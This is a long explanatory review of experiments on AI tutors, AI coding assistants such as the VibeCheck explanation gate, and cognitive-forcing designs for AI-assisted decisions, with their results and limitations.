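The Socratic group differed from the others in several ways. Its members could try again, worked on smaller pieces of the problem, and received comments on each attempt and a good deal of encouragement. Asher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of these differences mattered. They also point out that a developer might get the same benefits without a language model by writing questions for common mistakes in advance and letting people retry until they succeed. The model cost about 12 cents per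 person.

The Socratic group also practised for about six minutes longer. The others took a little over two minutes per problem, so in that time they could have done two or three more, nearly doubling their practice. Asher and colleagues predict that the tutor would still do better if practice time were equal, at least for people with many gaps in their knowledge, but they haven't tested this.

The tutor seldom asked for reasons, so the experiment provides little evidence about self-explanation. It provides better evidence for guided correction, in which a tutor breaks a failed problem into questions the learner can answer. None of the participants could yet do the task alone, and older studies found that tutoring dialogue had the greatest benefit over reading for such learners.

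The experiment can't show whether the gain lasts, because the test followed within minutes. The participants were also adults who had a reason to answer the tutor, because they earned money by finishing. A child doing homework may not have such a reason.

### Less frustration despite the longer session

The tutor's effect on people's experience was clearer than its effect on learning. People in the Socratic group reported less frustration than those in the explanation groups (by 0.39 SD) and found the session more interesting and less draining and effortful (by 0.38 SD for the latter two), although it took them nearly twice as long. The drop in perceived effort was larger among people with lower starting scores, even though Asher and colleagues had worried that questions would be hardest on those who knew least.

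A likely reason is that people in the other groups had no chance to correct a mistake, because they were told they were wrong, saw the answer and moved on. In the Socratic group, each corrected mistake was associated with about as large a drop in frustration as a problem solved at the first attempt. This is only a correlation, and people who find the work easier may both correct more mistakes and feel less frustrated. But it suggests that people enjoyed eventually succeeding, and perhaps not the questions themselves. The tutor's steady praise may also have helped.

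Dropouts could also distort the comparison. The 400 participants are those who finished, and if annoyed people had abandoned the long Socratic session, the ones left would look more content. Each of the four groups ended up with 99 to 101 people, so this probably didn't happen on a large scale.

### NUMI: the same lesson, fewer problems

The second Tennessee experiment is stronger on two of these points because it took place in ordinary maths lessons and tested students a week later. Oreopoulos and colleagues built a practice website called NUMI, and nearly 7,000 students in grades 6 to 8 used it for one lesson in March 2026. Each student watched a video and practised one of two topics.

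The website randomly gave about half the students an AI tutor. When students without it made a mistake, they saw a worked solution. When students with it made their first mistake, the tutor named the likely misconception and took them through the solution, asking a question at each step. They could answer many with a click, though some required a short typed reply. After later mistakes, the website alternated between showing the solution and starting another walkthrough.

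*NUMI, Mastery Learning, and Short-Duration Math Practice* (2026), the plan for analysing the experiment, calls these walkthroughs "forced". According to Oreopoulos and colleagues, however, students could always skip them, so "forced" means only that the tutor started by itself.

Separately, the website randomly assigned about half the students to a mastery rule, which required them to get three questions in a row right before moving on. The researchers expected the tutor to work better with this rule, because students who can move on after a mistake have little reason to understand it. Students with both the rule and the tutor averaged 2.3 walkthroughs, and 42% typed at least one substantial message about the maths.

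The table compares students with and without the tutor in the first exercise, where all of them were under the mastery rule.

| First exercise, under the mastery rule | Without AI tutor | With AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Questions completed | about 10 | about 7 |
| Next attempt correct after a mistake | 32% | 40% |
| Minutes from a mistake to the next correct answer | 5.3 | 8.2 |

The tutor made students slower but more accurate. Some of the improvement came from a different feature, a button that gave a hint about the first step before students tried a problem. The researchers estimate that the button accounts for most of the tutor's advantage right after a mistake on the first question. After a mistake on the second question, the advantage was 9 points, at least 6 of which remained after the researchers allowed for the button.

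A week later, students took a test with one question on each exercise. On the question that matched the first exercise, 40.2% of students with the tutor were right, compared with 37.0% of those without it. This difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.065). The two groups did equally well on the matching question from the topic they hadn't practised, as one would expect if the gain came from the practice.

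However, the analysis plan named a different main measure, the score on both practised questions minus the score on both unpractised ones. By that measure, the tutor's advantage under the mastery rule was about 0.03 of a question, too small to distinguish from zero. Without the mastery rule, students with the tutor did no better than students without the tutor. The plan is dated 9 April, several days after the week of the test, so it offers less protection than usual against choosing a measure to suit the data.

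Oreopoulos and colleagues also report a gain of 5.9 points in harder topics and none in easier ones. The difficulty labels are doubtful, though, because students without the tutor scored 44% on test questions from the supposedly harder topics and 30% on those from the easier ones. The result is therefore weak evidence that questions help most when students are stuck.

NUMI's results help answer the question about time that the fence experiment left open. All the students had the same lesson, so those with the tutor did fewer problems because they spent time on its questions. They still did at least as well as the other students a week later, much like the students in the geometry tutor experiment who explained their steps and practised half as much.

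The mastery rule also provides a rough test of whether extra practice helps. Among students without the tutor, it nearly doubled the questions they completed in the first exercise, from 5.2 to 9.8, and added almost seven minutes. Many more of them reached three correct answers in a row, but they did no better on the test a week later. Extra problems with worked solutions are evidently not always a good use of time, so six more minutes of ordinary practice might have done little for the other groups in the fence experiment, though adults tested immediately could well respond differently.

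### Eedi: human tutors check the AI's questions

Unlike these two experiments, the trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) involved human tutors. Its 165 pupils, aged 13 to 15 and from five British secondary schools, used Eedi, a maths website with multiple-choice questions. When they got the first question on a topic wrong, 91 received a written hint about their likely misconception, and the other 74 entered a chat with a tutor.

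Chats were randomly assigned either to a human tutor who wrote every message or to Google's LearnLM, which drafted messages for a human tutor to approve, edit or replace before the pupil saw them. LearnLM was instructed to be Socratic and not to give the answer. The tutors approved 74% of its 3,617 drafts unchanged and found only five factual errors.

After the help, pupils tried the same question again. They got it right 65% of the time after a hint, 91% after a chat with a human tutor and 93% after a chat that LearnLM drafted. These figures are weak evidence of learning, since a pupil could work out the answer in the chat and then select it. The first question on the next topic is a better test. Pupils got it right 56% of the time after a hint, 61% after a human tutor's chat and 66% after one drafted by LearnLM.

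The gap of 5.5 points between the two kinds of chat may be due to chance, because the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points. The interval may also be too narrow, because the roughly 700 chats came from only 74 pupils, and results from the same pupil tend to be alike.

Even if the gap is real, the trial can't show that questioning caused it. The trial compared tutors who had AI drafts with tutors who didn't, and both could ask as many questions as they liked. The same 17 tutors worked both with and without drafts, often on the same day. Three of the five tutors interviewed said they had learned from the AI's messages. One had previously tried to identify a pupil's misconception alone, but began to see the value of asking why the pupil chose an answer. If tutors also asked such questions when working without drafts, the two arrangements became more alike, and the trial would understate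 any benefit of the AI's style.

The comparison with written hints doesn't isolate the effect of questioning either. As in the trials of study mode, pupils got other help along with the questions, and here they also had the attention of a real person. Pupils could cancel a chat before it began and get a hint instead, and the researchers counted these cases as hints. If the least patient pupils cancelled most often, this made hints look less effective than they were.

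### When the questions should stop

The tutors' edits are more informative about questioning than the scores are. Tutors most often changed a draft because of the pace of the conversation (44% of edits), usually to let a pupil who had found the answer move on. All five interviewed tutors described pupils becoming exasperated. In one case, after a pupil had chosen the right answer, LearnLM's draft included a request for the pupil to explain in their own words why it was right. The tutor deleted the request and explained the step instead.

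This seems to contradict the fence experiment, where questions were associated with less frustration. The difference may be that the fence tutor questioned people only while their equation was wrong, whereas LearnLM often asked why even after a correct answer. Learners may find questions less frustrating when they help fix a mistake than when they delay the next problem. The two studies differed in too many other ways to prove this, including the age of the learners and whether they were paid.

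If this explanation is right, the questions that pupils most resent may be the ones that get them to connect an answer with a principle. The geometry tutor asked for reasons only after students had entered a correct answer, and its students did better on unfamiliar problems. The fence tutor let students move on once they had a correct answer, and they improved only on the skills they had practised. As a compromise, a tutor could ask for a reason after only some correct answers, for example when a student has needed several hints and may have guessed the last step.

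## VibeCheck: programmers explain AI-written code before using it

Programmers who let an AI write their code can get a correct answer without knowing why it is correct. This matters when the code later fails and someone has to find the fault.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) measured how much understanding people lose when AI writes their code. The participants were 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, one of which was a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. Half could also use a chat assistant that would write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI.

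People with the assistant scored 4.15 points (0.74 SD) lower on average, which would put their average member at about the 23rd percentile of the other group. They finished only about two minutes sooner, which could be chance. The score gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. People without AI had run into more errors while working (a median of three, against one) and had to resolve them alone, which was probably good practice.

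Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant. The table combines their results with the group sizes from Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026).

| How people used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
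| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, close to the 67% Anthropic gives for those who worked without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked better questions may have been more curious or capable to begin with. And only five people let the AI write code and still did well. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that in Contractor and Reyes's essay experiment, the people who gained were also mainly those who had asked the AI to explain concepts.

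People who typed out the AI's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it but scored about the same, so slowing people down may not be enough to raise their scores.

Tools that edit a programmer's files directly leave even less for the person to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code, and others used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines. The agent's users built better first versions but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. They could review and reject each edit, but those who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less. Users still preferred agents because they were quick and easy.

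The loss is sometimes smaller. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, asked 35 people to find planted faults in short pieces of code. Participants found 88.5% of the faults in code they had written alone, 80% in code they had produced with AI and 66.9% in code they had never seen. They evidently learned something about the code by producing it with AI, though less than by writing it alone. Ten participants said they had checked the AI's code only superficially.

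### How the gate works

*Mitigating “Epistemic Debt” in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) tests VibeCheck, an add-on for the code editor Cursor that requires programmers to explain AI-written code before using it. The name refers to "vibe coding", which means describing what a program should do and accepting the AI's code without studying it.

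Suppose a learner is building an app for choosing university courses and asks for an "Enroll" button. The AI writes the code in a side panel. When the learner clicks "Apply" to add the code to the app, VibeCheck holds it back and opens a box asking the learner to explain the code's causal logic and how it handles "state updates", which are changes to the data the app holds, such as the list of chosen courses.

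A second AI model grades the reply from 1 to 5. If the grade is 3 or higher, the learner can add the code. Otherwise, the box stays locked and shows feedback meant to guide the learner without revealing the answer, and the learner tries again. If learners try to get around the box by editing the file directly, VibeCheck undoes the change.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the code, and GPT-4o was the grader. Sankaranarayanan chose models from different companies because a model may favour text in its own style. The table paraphrases some of the examples that define the grades.

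| Grade | Outcome | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fail | Clicking the button adds the course to the list, and the list updates. |
| 2 | Fail | A function sends the course's ID to the database and then changes the screen. |
| 3 | Pass | The code waits for the database to confirm before it updates the list, so the screen and the database stay in step. |
| 5 | Pass | The code updates the list immediately but reverses the change if the request fails, so the two end up matching. |

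A learner could write the first explanation without opening the code. The second names a real step but not the reason for it. The third explains the purpose of the wait, which someone would need to know if the list and the database ever disagreed. Requiring the reason makes this a harder test than the geometry tutor's, which accepted the name of a theorem.

### An experiment with 78 novices

Sankaranarayanan recruited students and recent graduates of coding courses who knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, the toolkit they would use. They had 90 minutes to build the course app, which had to let users log in, choose courses and see timetable clashes. One group of 26 worked by hand, another had the AI, and a third had the AI with the gate. An automatic test checked 12 features of each app.

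Sankaranarayanan then turned off the AI and planted a fault in each person's app. The altered code no longer waited for the database and no longer reversed a change that had failed, so a course would appear as added but vanish when the user refreshed the page. Participants had 30 minutes to repair the fault.

| | By hand | AI | AI with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average app score | 65.2% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
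| Minutes spent building | 88.4 | 48.2 | 64.6 |
| Minutes of active work on the code | 88.4 | 18.5 | 36.3 |
| People who repaired the fault | 18 (69.2%) | 6 (23.1%) | 16 (61.5%) |

The gate group took about a third longer than the group with unrestricted AI but was much faster than the people working by hand. The two AI groups' app scores did not differ detectably, but the gate may have reduced quality slightly, since a rough 95% interval runs from 2 points better to 8 points worse for the gate group.

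The gap in repairs was 38 points, or ten people. The usual formula for the standard error of a difference between two proportions is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the proportions and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. With proportions of 0.615 and 0.231 and 26 people in each group, it gives about 0.126, or 12.6 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 25 points either way, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 14 to 63 points. The gate group's advantage is therefore unlikely to be chance, but its true size could be modest or enormous.

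By the same calculation, the gate group could be anywhere from 33 points below the people who worked by hand to 18 points above them. That range is too wide to conclude that people who explain AI code understand it as well as people who write their own. This comparison is also harder to interpret because the people working by hand ran out of time before finishing their apps. Sankaranarayanan argues that the repair was a fair test because all participants had already had the correct code in their own apps, but this argument applies only to the two AI groups.

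The app scores provide no evidence that explaining the code exposed the AI's mistakes before they reached the app. However, unrestricted AI already scored 92.4%, which left little room for improvement.

### Was it the explaining?

Sankaranarayanan says the results isolate the gate as the cause, since the two AI groups otherwise had the same model and task. That is reasonable for the gate as a whole, but besides requiring an explanation, the gate interrupted people, gave them feedback and kept them working on the code for longer. Any of these could have helped, and Sankaranarayanan concedes that the interruption may have contributed.

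Extra time could also explain the gate group's results. That group spent about twice as long actively working on the code as the group with unrestricted AI, and across all three groups, repairs rose with active time. Shen and Tamkin's finding about typing and pasting is some evidence against this, but it comes from small groups whose members chose their own method. A better test would give a fourth group the same extra minutes to read the code, perhaps with an explanation written by the AI.

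The planted fault was also in a state update, and the gate had asked how the code handled state updates. The grader's model answers describe the two safeguards that Sankaranarayanan later removed: waiting for the database and reversing a failed change. Of the people in the gate group who repaired the fault, 64% said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. They may have learned how their app worked or just which part of it to suspect.

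A designer could reasonably ask about the parts of the code most likely to fail. But to show that the gate builds broader understanding, an experiment would need to plant a fault in a part the question didn't cover, such as the code that detects timetable clashes.

Participants also did the repair task right after building, so the result doesn't show whether they would still understand the code a month later, when a real fault might appear. And it comes from one small study of novices by the tool's designer.

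In the group with unrestricted AI, the six people who repaired the fault had asked for an explanation an average of 4.2 times, compared with 0.4 times for the other 20. Like Shen and Tamkin's results, this suggests that some people will question the AI's code without being required to. It can't show that requiring the others to do so would have the same effect.

### An earlier test with a weaker result

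As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the VibeCheck experiment, although Sankaranarayanan has released the program and test materials. The closest comparison is an earlier experiment by Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024), reported in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, which tested seven ways of making students work with AI code before using it.

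One of them, Explain-before-Usage, closely resembled VibeCheck. It showed the code, highlighted an important part and asked a short question about it. A model graded the answer from 0 to 5 and gave feedback. After three tries, students saw the correct answer. They had to get through three to five questions before they could use the code. Unlike VibeCheck, it would eventually let students use the code even if they had understood none of it.

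The 82 students practised on four tasks and then wrote two similar programs without AI. None of the seven techniques did reliably better than giving students the code with an explanation, and Explain-before-Usage did not score in the top three. Students using Lead-and-Reveal, who chose what the program should do next before they saw each line, had the highest average on the final tasks, 58.3, compared with 31.5 for students who were just given the code. Since each group had only 10 or 11 students, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

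It also gives a little more evidence about time. Students who had to retype the AI's code line by line took about 73% longer than those who were given it, but they weren't among the three best groups either.

The two experiments' results are compatible because Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested whether students could write new code, while Sankaranarayanan tested whether they could repair code they already had. An explanation gate may help people work with the code they explained without making them better programmers.

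### Annoyance and empty explanations

At first, 72% of the gate group called the gate "annoying" or "an obstacle", though that isn't a whole number of people out of 26, so perhaps not everyone answered. One participant had been about to click "Apply" and move on but, on seeing the box, realised they didn't know why the state was updating. The participants were paid by the hour and couldn't turn the gate off. Programmers who could turn it off might do so before they saw any benefit.

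Participants encountered the gate an average of 6.6 times and spent a median of 14.2 minutes on it in total, or about two minutes each time. They needed 2.4 attempts on average to pass. If every encounter ended in a pass, about 240 of the 412 explanations they submitted failed. In 62% of the failed explanations, participants repeated their request to the AI or the names in the code without saying what caused what.

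Users may write such replies to get past the gate with as little thought as possible, as when one of Chen and Gero's participants padded prompts with single letters. But a novice who doesn't understand the code may have nothing better to write. The gate treats both cases alike, which is reasonable if its feedback helps the novice. About half the encounters ended on the second attempt, so one round of feedback was often enough to get an acceptable explanation.

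The feedback might also have been enough to teach people how to pass the grading. Someone told that an explanation lacks a causal link can add "which ensures that" and a plausible ending. One participant gave mostly empty explanations and built an app that scored 82%, but couldn't repair the fault.

A user can also have an AI write the explanation. The assistant that wrote the code can usually explain it, and a good explanation should pass. Blocking pasted text would not stop a user from retyping the explanation or getting one on a phone. Retyping an AI's explanation may teach the user something, but it isn't self-explanation. A follow-up question about what would happen if one line were removed would be harder to prepare for, though a determined user could give that to the AI too.

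### How well can a model grade explanations?

An explanation gate depends on accurate grading. Programming teachers have worked on grading explanations automatically for years, because they often ask students to describe in plain English what a piece of code does. In 2021, Fowler and colleagues built a grader that looked only at which words an answer contained. It did about as well as typical human graders, according to *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026), but it could only mark answers right or wrong. It also needed many human-graded answers to each question, so it wouldn't work for code an AI has just written.

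Smith and Zilles devised a method that avoids this by having a language model write new code from the student's description and testing whether the new code does the same thing as the original. But *Counting the Trees in the Forest* (2025) points out that a line-by-line description passes even if the student has no idea what the code is for. VibeCheck's scale is meant to catch this by giving higher scores to explanations of causes and connections than to lists of steps, though it also requires more judgement from the grader.

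That judgement can differ greatly from a teacher's. *Mark My Works Autograder for Programming Courses* (Qiu, Azimi and Lensky, 2026) compared a language model's grades with human grades for 79 pieces of student work. The model's grades averaged 60 and the human grades 81, with no reliable correlation between them. The two distributions had similar shapes, which Qiu and colleagues found reassuring, but a student's good work could still get a low grade. The model graded code rather than explanations, so a grader like VibeCheck's may do better. Still, designers should compare a grader's judgements with people's before letting it block anyone's work.

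### What working programmers use

Most tools and rules for professionals don't require an explanation. Claude Code's Learning style is optional, and so is its Explanatory style, which adds comments for users to read, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026).

Approval is a more common requirement than explanation. In its automatic mode, Claude Code by default won't add a change to a project's shared code until a person has approved it, according to the product documentation cited in *Where Accountability Lives* (2026). But people can approve code they couldn't explain. Amazon went further during a 90-day "code safety reset", when it required two reviewers and formal documentation for changes to about 335 critical systems. Someone who has to document a change may have to work out what it does, but the description of the policy doesn't suggest that anyone tested this.

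Ginac (2026), in *Epistemological Debt*, argues that review isn't enough even when the reviewer is an expert. Ginac imagines an engineer who built a payment system and has approved every AI-written change to it since. When customers are charged twice, the engineer first looks where the original system would have failed, but one of the changes has moved the cause elsewhere. The example is invented, but it illustrates how experts' knowledge can go out of date, a risk that VibeCheck's experiment with novices couldn't test.

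Some people require themselves to understand AI-written code before using it. A student quoted in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) did this and also rewrote the code. Many professionals don't set themselves this requirement. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes teams that knowingly accept working code before they can explain it, then have the AI fix any faults.

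That may often be a sensible choice. Sankaranarayanan's participants had to repair the fault without AI, but a current coding agent could probably do it in minutes. Being able to repair code unaided matters more to someone learning to program, or to a team that must check the AI's repair or work when the AI is unavailable. For other people, explaining every block of code for two minutes may take more time than it saves, particularly when an agent writes many blocks at once. Ginac suggests having people work through a change for themselves only if its failure would affect many other parts of a system, but says that none of the proposed remedies, including this one, has been validated.

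## Decision support: people commit to a judgement before seeing advice

A doctor reading a scan or a bank employee assessing a loan can keep using the AI until they make a decision, unlike the programmers who had to repair code without it. An assistant may be able to improve that decision by getting them to form their own judgement before they accept the AI's.

This approach, called cognitive forcing, comes from medicine. Doctors often misdiagnose because they jump to a conclusion, not because they lack knowledge, so forcing designs include checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and requests to rule out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice. The experiment predates ChatGPT, and some later tests have been less encouraging, but researchers still cite it as evidence that forcing works.

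### Three ways to delay advice about a meal

Buçinca and colleagues analysed the choices of 199 American adults recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate to remove. They then chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. Each choice had about ten options.

A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace in each meal. It correctly identified the main source of carbohydrate in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked that source and suggested replacing an ingredient that contained little carbohydrate. For a plate of pasta and salad, for example, it might suggest replacing the tomatoes instead of the pasta.

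The researchers tried three forcing designs. In one, people made both choices themselves, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds. In another, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image. For comparison, two ordinary designs showed the suggestion immediately with an explanation, and another had no AI. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove.

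| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but people still followed the AI's wrong advice about half the time, and people without AI did much better on the same meals. Forcing made no detectable difference to accuracy across all meals.

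The three forcing designs did not differ detectably, so there is no evidence that people who had to decide first did better than people who only had to wait. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people form their own idea of the answer while they wait, which would make the two designs more alike than they look. But on average fewer than 50 people used each design, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

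### Who benefited and who minded

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The differences were small. On a five-point scale, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but both differences could be due to chance. They found the task no more difficult.

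The main evidence for a trade-off between effectiveness and popularity is that people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. This correlation doesn't show that effective designs are unpopular, because someone who trusts an AI is more likely to follow its bad advice under any design.

The researchers also tested whether forcing helps some people more than others. They measured participants' need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and compared the higher-scoring half with the lower-scoring half. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions, which included choosing the best replacement, from 2% to 11% in the higher-scoring half. In the lower-scoring half, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing may widen the gap between people who enjoy effortful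 thinking and people who don't.

That conclusion is less certain than it sounds. Both halves became much better at choosing the ingredient to remove. The higher-scoring half gained 21 points and the lower-scoring half gained 17. Only one half's gain on the complete decision was statistically significant, but that is poor evidence that the gains differed.

Surprisingly, the forcing designs reduced trust and the wish to use the system among people who enjoyed thinking, while the other half's ratings hardly changed. A designer therefore can't assume that people who dislike mental effort will be the first to object. Buçinca and colleagues suggest adapting the amount of forcing to the person. Later work on adaptive support, such as *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, also treats need for cognition as an important difference between users.

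### Why catching more mistakes may not raise accuracy

Forcing made people better at catching the AI's mistakes about meals, but their overall accuracy stayed the same. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) suggests this is because forcing also made people rely less on the AI's correct advice. The published averages are consistent with this, implying that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with forcing. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the 19-point gain there was nearly cancelled out by the 5-point loss on the other three-quarters.

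The same problem can arise whenever an AI is usually right. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a forcing design cuts people's acceptance of its wrong advice by 20 percentage points. Wrong advice makes up 10% of cases, so this raises accuracy by 2 points. But if people also reject an extra 3% of the right advice, which makes up the other 90% of cases, this lowers accuracy by 2.7 points. Overall accuracy then falls by 0.7 points, even though overreliance has dropped a great deal and underreliance has grown only slightly.

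In general,

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × a − p × b

where p is the share of advice that is right, a is the fall in acceptance of wrong advice, and b is the fall in acceptance of right advice. The formula assumes that each rejection reverses the outcome, so that rejecting wrong advice always produces a right decision and rejecting right advice always produces a wrong one. This holds for yes-or-no questions. The table shows how much right advice people can start to reject before they lose everything they gain from a 20-point fall in overreliance.

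| How often the AI is right | Extra rejection of right advice that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| 60% | 13.3 points |
| 75% | 6.7 points |
| 90% | 2.2 points |
| 98% | 0.4 points |

When there are more than two options, forcing can improve accuracy only if people reject even less of the AI's right advice, because someone who rejects the AI's wrong ingredient may pick another wrong one. If people who reject wrong advice find the right answer only half the time, the gain in the 90% example shrinks from 2 points to 1, while the loss from rejecting right advice stays the same.

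Forcing can still be worthwhile when it lowers accuracy, because some mistakes do more harm than others. A pharmacist who wrongly rejects an AI's advice on a dose may lose a few minutes checking it, but one who wrongly accepts it may poison a patient. As AI systems become more accurate, though, designers have less reason to use forcing for every decision and more reason to identify the cases where the AI is likely to be wrong. Buçinca and colleagues also recommend reserving forcing for the small share of cases where it should help most. This requires a system that can detect when it is unreliable, because a mistake made with high confidence would not trigger forcing.

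### Radiologists who read the X-ray first

*Who Goes First?* (2022) tested the order of human and AI judgement with 19 veterinary radiologists employed by the company Mars, who had a median of nine years' experience. Each examined 40 animal X-rays and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's results alongside the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first, then clicked a button to reveal the AI's results and could revise their answers.

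The usual argument for having people commit first is that it prevents anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Buçinca and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Green and Chen in which people made better decisions when they made an initial decision before seeing the AI's recommendation.

Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start showed signs of anchoring. The AI placed a red triangle beside any finding it considered at least 60% likely. When its confidence was just below that threshold, these radiologists marked the finding as present 20% of the time, compared with 48% when it was just above. Among radiologists who decided before seeing the results, the figures were 25% and 40%. Some increase is reasonable, since findings above the threshold may have been easier to see, but the larger jump in the first group suggests that the triangle itself influenced them.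 The effect came mostly from findings that were not critical to the animal's health.

However, the radiologists who decided first seem to have anchored on their own judgements. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements after seeing the AI's. Even when they disagreed with the AI, they changed their judgement only about 5% of the time.

The radiologists who decided first may have had good reasons for rarely revising their judgements. About half of the findings that the AI flagged were false alarms, according to most of the radiologists who had labelled the images, and revising meant reopening a case they had just finished. But the AI was right on 94% of all findings, compared with 90% for the radiologists who decided first and 91% for those who saw its results immediately, so ignoring it almost completely was probably not the best policy.

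The results for findings on which experts seldom disagree resemble the trade-off in the formula. The radiologists who decided first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). If the AI was right on these findings as often as it was overall, deciding first would lower accuracy by about 1.6 points. Both differences could be due to chance because there were so few radiologists, so the experiment is more useful as an illustration of the trade-off than as a measurement of it.

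Committing to an answer can also change how people judge the advice that follows. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* that psychologists trusted an AI's recommendations about mental health patients more, and accepted them more often, when the recommendations matched expert judgement. Someone who has already decided may therefore judge the AI's quality by whether it agrees with them. They would then be more likely to reject a second opinion when it differs from their own, which is when it is most useful.

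### When the AI's advice is biased

Vejandla and colleagues (2026) found no benefit from forcing in a more serious kind of decision. Their 373 participants assessed the risk of violence in psychiatric cases with help from an AI that gave biased recommendations. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce the effect of that bias on decisions, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. This fits Buçinca and colleagues' concern that forcing might help such people less.

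The experiment differs from the one about meals because it concerned bias instead of isolated mistakes. People could check the meal photographs for pasta themselves. A recommendation to treat a particular patient as dangerous may seem reasonable however long someone thinks about it, and the bias may show only when someone compares how the AI treats many patients from different groups. If so, forcing people to think about one case at a time would do little good.

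Thinking harder helps only if people can check the advice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 participants in total, found that the AI's explanations reduced overreliance only when checking its answer took less effort than doing the task alone. So a designer can either push people to make an effort or make the advice easier to check. The second approach doesn't require the user to answer anything.

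Rewording biased advice may also reduce its influence. In a 2022 experiment reported in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. Without AI advice, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, they chose the police more often in emergencies involving African-American or Muslim men. But when the same kind of AI attached a descriptive flag to a case instead of recommending an action, people kept to their original, unbiased decisions.

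The flag left the decision to users without requiring an attempt first, and would presumably annoy them less than a compulsory pause. It may have worked only by making the advice easier to ignore, in which case it would also reduce the influence of good advice.

### Asking for a decision and asking for reasons

A person can commit to a decision without having a reason for it. In the meal experiment, people who decided first only had to pick two items from lists, so they could guess. The veterinary radiologists recorded their diagnoses, how likely each finding was and whether they wanted a second opinion, but not what in the image led them to those judgements. Neither procedure is self-explanation, though both may lead some people to explain things to themselves.

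When the AI disagrees, a radiologist who has recorded only "fracture" can only compare that verdict with the AI's, while one who has also noted a dark line across the third rib can go back and check whether the line is really a fracture. But someone who has written an argument for an answer may feel more attached to it, so asking for reasons could make anchoring worse. Neither experiment compared recording a decision alone with recording a decision and a reason.

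Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) blur this distinction when they describe Buçinca's experiment as one in which users had to consider why the AI might be wrong. None of its three designs asked for that. Their own experiment comes closer to asking for it. It tested questions about the plans that AI systems often write before carrying out a task, because a user who approves a bad plan is likely to get a bad result.

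The 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Participants first gave an opinion on whether the work was ready to use. One group then answered a question about the assumptions behind at least one step, either choosing from a list or writing their own answer. Another group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

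People who were asked about assumptions missed the fewest planted errors, and those asked what would happen if a step failed missed the most. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. But the difference was statistically reliable only between the two groups that were asked questions. Neither group differed reliably from people who were asked no question, so the main comparison does not show that asking either question helped.

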